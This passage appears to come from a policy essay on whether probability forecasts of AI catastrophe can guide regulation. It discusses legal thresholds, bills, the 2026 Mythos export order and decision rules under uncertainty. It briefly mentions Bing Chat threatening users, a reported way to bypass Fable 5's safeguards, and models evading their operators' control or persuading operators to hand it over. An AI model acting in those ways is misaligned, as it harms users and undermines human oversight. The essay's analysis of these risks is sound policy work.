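The result depends heavily on the baseline. Any past trend below 8.7 points a year would have put Mythos Preview over the threshold, and Epoch AI's own trend before reasoning models was 6 points a year. The two versions of the index use different tests, so their numbers are not strictly comparable. A regulator would have to set the baseline before anyone knew which models would cross the threshold.

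A fivefold trigger would also respond late. A company whose pace of progress doubled and stayed there would meet Anthropic's threshold after a year but never meet the common fivefold one. METR found something close to this at Anthropic in November 2026. If the pace instead rose smoothly, doubling every year, it would take 2.3 years to reach five times its starting level. By then the company would have made as much progress as it would have in almost six years at the old pace. The paper also notes that companies could delay a release to stay under the threshold, so auditors may need to see models before release.

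### What existing rules require companies to estimate

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring risk forecasts. Signatories have to estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, though they may do so in words instead of numbers. They define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable. They also have to give a range of dates or a probability distribution for when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level their models have reached. The Code lets them draw on surveys and other forecasters for this capability forecast.

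California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they set their thresholds and assess catastrophic risks, but they don't have to estimate the probability of any of those risks. Anterola and colleagues point out that the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own framework but not for failing to meet a common standard. A developer is therefore safer from penalties if it keeps to a loose threshold than if it sets a strict one and breaks it.

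Two more states will add to these duties. According to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. These audits check compliance, so they can show whether a company followed its own procedure but not whether its risk estimate was sound.

### Bills before Congress

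The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contains something close to an expected-harm test. Independent organisations would assess whether the largest developers had reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. For example, a hypothetical model might bring $20 billion a year in benefits but risk causing a $1 trillion disaster. It would pass if the yearly chance of disaster were 1%, because the expected harm would be $10 billion a year, but fail at 3%, when the expected harm would be $30 billion. Forecasters' risk estimates differ by far more than a factor of three, so the choice of assessor could determine whether a model passes.

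The bill also settles part of the argument about baselines. It excludes harm from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A company could therefore defend itself by showing that a textbook contains similar information, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot provides it.

The same bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, only the risk has to be imminent, so a model already on sale might qualify even if any harm were years away. Anthropic's draft bill would let a judge halt a model over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more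 than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. As reported, the draft sets no minimum probability either.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three major bills before Congress by early December. All three would let the government block dangerous models. A revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards.

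The SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how fast a developer improves its models or increases the compute and other inputs that go into them. Such a limit would resemble the trend-based trigger but could apply before a jump in capability rather than after. Regulators would need a reliable measure of progress, and they would have to choose a safe speed without an accepted estimate of how much harm each increase in speed adds.

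Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, although the commerce secretary would have emergency powers almost immediately. If the length of tasks that AI can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold over those 18 months.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. This rule would depend less on forecasting because regulators would still have to decide which models count as powerful, but would not need to predict the harm from each one.

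### Two decisions in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic finished Mythos Preview and, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The evidence that Anterola and colleagues describe consists of test results, not estimates of how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles. The model also completed the 32-step attack in three of ten attempts at first and six of ten in a later evaluation, and it found a previously unknown flaw in the FreeBSD operating system by itself.

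Anthropic's safety framework had no cyber threshold, so none of its rules required this restriction. OpenAI did have one, and that same month it classified GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards and limited some uses to vetted customers. Anterola and colleagues present the contrast as an argument for common thresholds. The contrast shows that Anthropic's choice was discretionary, not that Anthropic was lax, since it restricted its model more tightly than OpenAI did. Another company with no threshold and the same test results could have released the model to everyone without breaking its own rules.

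The US Commerce Department made the second decision on 12 June, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included foreigners working for Anthropic. The company shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

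The government did not publish the letter. According to Anthropic, officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the letter cited "national security authorities" as its basis. None of these accounts mentions a probability or an estimate of damage, though officials may have had one and kept it secret.

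A way around the safeguards is evidence that attackers can get access to a model, but it doesn't show how much harm they would do with it. An estimate of that harm would have needed to include American criminals, whom the order did not cover. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Without a published forecast, outsiders cannot calculate how much risk the 18-day restriction prevented.

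## Whether the estimates are too speculative to guide policy

Some people think policy should depend on the probability of an AI catastrophe, though few laws do. They argue that if AI has a 5% or 10% chance of causing human extinction, governments should slow its development. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reply that nobody knows the chance well enough to justify such a policy. They argued this in July 2024 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, and reissued the essay in autumn 2026, when such figures had become common in public debate.

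In a new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor add that they don't think forecasters intend to mislead, and that putting numbers on forecasts is usually good. Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using probabilities of existential catastrophe as grounds for public policy.

### What a government must be able to explain

Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the principle that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who acts on a forecast therefore owes people an explanation and has to get it from the forecaster, whereas someone who predicts the winner of a horse race owes nobody an explanation. The duty is greater when a rule's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. A ban on openly released AI models, for example, would require the people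 who benefit from them to make a sacrifice because of a speculative risk.

This principle also explains why the essay lists reasons forecasters might exaggerate the risk but none why they might underestimate it. Narayanan and Kapoor defend the omission in a footnote, arguing that whoever wants to restrict freedom has to prove the case. That is a reasonable rule about who must argue first, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller. A government that permits a dangerous activity also makes a choice for people who never agreed to the danger.

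### Past cases and theory

A forecaster can try to meet this duty by pointing to similar events in the past. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this works better for some events than others. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one, while estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses. Political events are harder because it is less clear which past events are similar. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock notes that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider extinction from AI much harder still, because they see no useful precedent for it.

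Defenders of forecasting answer that people can make useful forecasts of unusual events. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. Some commentators were still ruling it out that week. But the forecasters could draw on many past invasions and on reports of troops gathering at the border. The example therefore supports forecasts of AI-assisted cybercrime, which has a baseline and frequent new data. It gives weaker support to forecasts of biological attacks, which are rare, and very little to estimates of extinction.

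With a good theory, forecasters can estimate a probability without past cases. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two thirds because he has worked out that the suspect is searching a known set of six busts for a hidden jewel. Astronomers similarly use physics to estimate the chance of an asteroid impact. Some AI forecasters have assumed that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is itself a guess and doesn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

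Causal models partly answer this objection, because critics can see their assumptions and replace them. Even Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two long-standing critics of environmental doom forecasts, recommends examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind precise-looking numbers. Researchers can check some inputs to the cyber models against recorded ransom payments, and some inputs to the biological models against laboratory trials. Joseph Carlsmith's six premises about power-seeking AI are just as visible, but no experiment measures how much harder it is to build a safe system than an unsafe one that is still attractive to use. A model of extinction can therefore show where two people disagree without giving either of them a reason to change their estimate.

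### Numbers without a method

Without data or theory, forecasters rely on judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor examined the reasons participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave for their estimates, and found speculation that anyone might offer. Participants suggested, for example, that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or might cool the planet because computers run faster in the cold. A careful forecaster also has to allow for the chance that their whole picture of the problem is wrong, and cannot get that probability from a model. Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a good track record is enough to make such estimates trustworthy. Their stronger reason is that skill at forecasting other subjects may not carry over to AI.

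One reply is that even a guess is clearer as a number. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because her p(doom), or estimated probability of an AI catastrophe, was only 15%. Experts were bewildered, since 15% is an enormous risk. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that officials turn numbers back into vague impressions. But if Khan had only called the risk low, nobody would have noticed the misunderstanding.

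Numbers can also expose contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted attack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, and says that such an attack would raise the estimate of extinction to one in 1,000. These answers can't all be right, because the attack alone would contribute

1% × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

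which is ten times the stated total. The sceptic has to change at least one of the three. The arithmetic doesn't show which, and as Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out, subjective probabilities only have to be consistent with one another, not with reality. This reply does apply to extinction, because checking for consistency requires no outcomes. But it supports using the numbers to clarify an argument, which is much less than treating them as grounds for a law.

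Publishing a number also makes a forecaster accountable, but only if people will learn the outcome. That condition holds for a forecast of next year's fraud losses but not for a forecast of extinction.

Defenders also argue that officials who refuse to name a probability still act on one. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. It breaks even when

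0.5 × p × $1,000 billion = $10 billion, so p = 2%

An official who rejects the rule after weighing only these costs and benefits is acting as if the chance were below 2%. The official might have another reason, such as doubting that the rule would work, but should then be able to give it. This holds for every kind of risk, including extinction, and is the best reason for officials to keep asking for estimates they don't fully trust.

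Uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusion that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, which they leave to a later essay to defend. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident whether a policy would raise or lower it. Their evidence supports the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown restrictions to be necessary.

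### Reasons to expect exaggeration

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published estimates are probably too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work with others who share that belief. In the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Forecasters are a selected group too, since many have ties to effective altruism.

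They add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens, which makes a high guess safer than a low one. But a forecast of 0.01% avoids the infinite penalty and scores almost as well as 0% if the event doesn't happen. Forecasters still do best on average by stating what they believe.

The objection about selection is more serious, though it doesn't show how much to lower the estimates. People who study a danger may worry about it because they know more, and people whose income depends on AI have a reason to play it down. Past errors don't show how much to adjust either, because they went in both directions. Forecasters underestimated AI's test scores in 2022 and later overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory. Data on losses would eventually reveal a shared bias in forecasts of cybercrime, but no comparable data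 would reveal one in forecasts of extinction. The objection therefore most weakens the extinction estimates, which are the ones people cite most.

### Which forecasts the sceptics accept

Narayanan and Kapoor's last worry is how officials would use the estimates. If the loss from extinction includes every life that might ever exist, even a tiny probability outweighs all other concerns. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Even if only living people count, a 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is 80 million expected deaths, which could justify very drastic measures, so they consider it vital that the 1% comes from a sound method. However, 1% is too high for the comparison to Pascal's wager to apply, since homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that.

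They do accept forecasts of well-defined milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a relevant record. But they warn that the definitions matter. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure, but the question defined parity as doing well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought meant little for policy. They also want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk from AI were negligible.

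In a 2026 follow-up, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor go further and accept expected-value reasoning for biological risk. They cite a 2019 report from a board convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank that warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The report put the cost of adequate preparation at $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries.

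A rough calculation shows why a policy like this doesn't need a precise forecast. The preparations would cost around $8 billion to $16 billion a year worldwide, while a loss of 5% of the world economy would then have been about $4.4 trillion. If the preparations prevented the whole loss, they would pay for themselves even if its yearly probability were only 0.2% to 0.4%, without counting any lives saved. If they prevented a tenth of it, the probability would need to be 2% to 4%. Governments nevertheless ignored most of the recommendations that at least 11 expert panels had made since 2009.

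Narayanan and Kapoor see the same neglect in cybersecurity, where hardly anyone models catastrophic failures. The insurance market Lloyd's of London has excluded severe state-backed attacks since 2022 and warns that losses could far exceed what insurers can absorb. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as something that makes these existing dangers worse, and they prefer general protection to fixing the AI models. So they disagree with the people who build cyber and biological risk models much less than the title of the 2024 essay suggests. The main dispute is about extinction and loss of control.

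### Waiting for evidence

People who ignore extinction estimates can still disagree about whether to regulate now. Bengio and colleagues report solid evidence for some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, while the evidence on future capabilities comes from modelling, controlled experiments and theory. Waiting for better evidence lets the technology move further ahead of the law, because the best systems improve from month to month and a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

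In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, and called for an approach based on science and empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) objects that the evidence available to governments is a biased sample, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them work for AI companies or receive funding from them.

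A clean record can also be falsely reassuring. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% (0.72⁹ ≈ 5%) under the method testers use for models with no observed failures.

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' long campaigns to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". The history is a useful warning, but it includes only dangers that turned out to be real. A fair comparison would also count false alarms, such as predictions by some writers in the 1960s that population growth would cause worldwide famines. The tobacco companies were also disputing evidence about people who had already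 died, whereas there are no past human extinctions to study.

Casper and colleagues make a more useful argument by distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, such as whether they may release a certain model. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report incidents or document their safety tests. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures. By February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States only one, a government institute for AI safety.

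If a government registers a harmless model by mistake, the result is some extra paperwork. Compulsory outside assessments are a heavier burden, and developers fear that their own reports will lead to lawsuits or stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if lawmakers found the information persuasive. They also point out that lawyers already advise companies not to write down the dangers their staff notice, so voluntary disclosure is likely to omit the most important information.

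The two camps have since moved closer. By mid-2025 Bommasani and colleagues were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, protect outside researchers from legal action and make large developers disclose more about their safety practices. These are rules about process, and the camps still disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it limits what developers may build. Compulsory incident reports could supply much of that evidence for cyberattacks within a year or two. They could also reveal warning signs of extinction risk, such as a model evading its operators' control, but people would still disagree about how much each sign should change the estimate.

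### Belief and plausibility

Another response is to replace the single probability with numbers that also show how little the forecaster knows. Lohn proposes asking each expert for three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). "Belief" is C, the strength of the evidence for the catastrophe. "Plausibility" is 1 − N, which is whatever the evidence against it leaves open.

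For the die with one star, two blank sides and three hidden ones, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief in a star is 1/6 and its plausibility is 4/6. Lohn calculates the probability by setting the hidden sides aside:

p = C / (C + N) = (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3

Two experts can arrive at the same probability from very different states of knowledge:

| Triplet [C, N, I] | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
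|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 / 1 = 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 / 0.004 = 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

The first expert claims to know everything relevant and regards the outcome as a matter of chance. The second knows almost nothing, so the 25% is fragile. If N were 0.001 instead of 0.003, the probability would be 50%. The 25% also depends on Lohn's formula, which in effect divides the ignorance in the same proportions as the evidence. Dividing the ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50%.

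Lohn applies this to the 2023 project in which sceptics and worried experts initially put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and 25%. The triplets [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] would produce those figures, respectively. In that case, both groups would see equally weak evidence for catastrophe and would differ only about the evidence against it and how much remains unknown. The groups' written arguments suggest that they also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophe, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle this.

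The method also combines experts who conflict. Suppose expert A is 15% certain of a catastrophe and 85% certain there won't be one, while B's figures are 20% and 80%. Multiplying each pair gives:

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03, agreement | 0.12, conflict |
| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, agreement |

The conflict adds up to 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.29. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, so the combined triplet is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29]. Belief in catastrophe is then 3%, and plausibility is 3% + 29% = 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 0.03 / 0.71 = 4.2% for catastrophe and 0.68 / 0.71 = 95.8% against. No ignorance is left, so belief and plausibility are both 4.2%.

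Both rules turn expert estimates of 15% and 20% into a belief of only 3% or 4% because they treat the experts as independent sources, each providing mostly evidence against catastrophe. Experts who have read the same papers are not independent, so for them Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, a kind of average, which gives about 17% in this example.

The result depends even more on what the experts mean by the remaining 85% and 80%. If they mean ignorance rather than confidence in safety, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. The combined ignorance is then 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, belief is 32% and plausibility is 100%. The same two statements can therefore lead to a belief of 3% or 32%. Lohn advises continuing to ask experts for a probability, but also asking how strong the evidence is on each side. This takes little effort and would remove some of the confusion.

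Lohn's approach only partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor. They want officials to ask for the evidence, as it does, but the answers are still guesses, and Lohn accepts that officials should be as sceptical of them as of probabilities. Plausibility could also mislead, because it is close to 100% for any event that people know little about. Lohn expects such alarming figures to encourage more aggressive policy, but a high plausibility may only mean that nobody has studied the question.

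### One decision under three rules

Officials still have to act, and there are several rules for acting when the probability is uncertain. In an invented example, a government fears an AI-assisted attack that would do $1 trillion in damage. Expert estimates of its chance over the next decade range from 0.1% to 10%. The government has three options:

- It can do nothing.
- It can strengthen the defences of hospitals and power grids. This costs $10 billion, saves $12 billion by preventing ordinary attacks, and cuts the chance of the disaster by 30%.
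- It can strengthen defences and also limit the release of the most capable models. The limit costs another $42 billion in lost business and raises the total cut to 80%.

If p is the chance without any action, the expected costs in billions of dollars are 1,000p for doing nothing, 700p − 2 for defences, and 200p + 40 for defences with the limit. The last column shows "regret", which is how much more an option costs than the best choice at the same p.

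| Option | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion | $40 billion |
| Defences | −$1.3 billion | $5 billion | $68 billion | $8 billion |
| Defences and limit | $40.2 billion | $42 billion | $60 billion | $41.5 billion |

An official who gives the lowest estimate an 80% chance of being right and the highest a 20% chance should use their weighted average, about 2.1%. At that probability, defences cost $12.6 billion and adding the limit costs $44.2 billion, so the official chooses defences alone. The limit is worth adding only if the average is above 8.4%, so the official needs to know whether the probability is above or below that figure, but not its exact value.

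**Precaution.** A cautious official plans for the highest credible estimate, 10%, and adds the limit, because $60 billion is less than $68 billion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a version of this for catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies his "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" to AI and concludes that it would justify regulation even without conclusive evidence. But precaution still requires a probability. If the highest credible estimate were 8%, the same official would choose defences alone. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) identifies this difficulty in a different debate, where precaution applies only to risks above some probability threshold and, under deep uncertainty, nobody can be confident which side of it a risk is on.

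Precaution can also allow for dangers that nobody has listed. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a leftover category for such surprises and gives it a weight, which somebody has to guess. Under its rule, the official should choose the safer option if that weight, multiplied by how much better the option does in a surprise, exceeds the other option's advantage in the foreseen cases. At a p of 2%, defences alone are $32 billion cheaper than adding the limit. If the limit would save $1 trillion in a surprise, the official should add it when the weight is above 3.2%.

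An official can instead make a robust choice, an option that is never far from the best. Defences have the smallest maximum regret, at $8 billion. They also pass Narayanan and Kapoor's test, because they save money even if the disaster is impossible. Sarma and colleagues recommend investments that are valuable in many scenarios, such as evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research. But a policy that helps when the risk is negligible may be far from sufficient when it is high, so this rule also depends on the range of estimates. If credible estimates went up to 30%, the largest regret would be $108 billion for defences alone and $41.5 billion with the limit added, so the official should add the limit.

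The government could also start with defences and add the limit only if monitoring showed that the chance was 10%. With the 80–20 weights above, perfect information would reduce the expected cost by 20% of $8 billion, or $1.6 billion. Waiting works only if the evidence arrives before the attack. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI advances as fast as some laboratory leaders expect, many preparations may not be ready in time.

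Extinction would be so great a loss that even a small probability of it could justify an expensive policy. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $1 million, a figure invented for illustration, the loss would be $8,000 trillion. A $42 billion restriction that halved the risk would then be worth its cost at any probability above about one in 100,000. Superforecasters' median of 0.38% and AI experts' 3% would both justify it, so their disagreement would not affect the decision. A complete halt to advanced AI that cost $10 trillion and halved the risk would break even at 0.25%. Both estimates exceed that, but if an official thought they were exaggerated tenfold and reduced them accordingly, only the experts' figure would still justify the halt.

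Both results assume that the policy halves the risk, and that assumption deserves at least as much scrutiny as the probability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes how a decision on a proposed treaty to stop work towards superintelligence could go wrong. Rejecting the treaty could lead to extinction, while signing it could deprive countries of AI's medical, scientific and economic benefits and leave them weaker than rivals that cheat. If a halt mainly handed the lead to less careful developers, it could increase the risk of extinction, and a higher estimate of that risk would then strengthen the case for rejecting the treaty.
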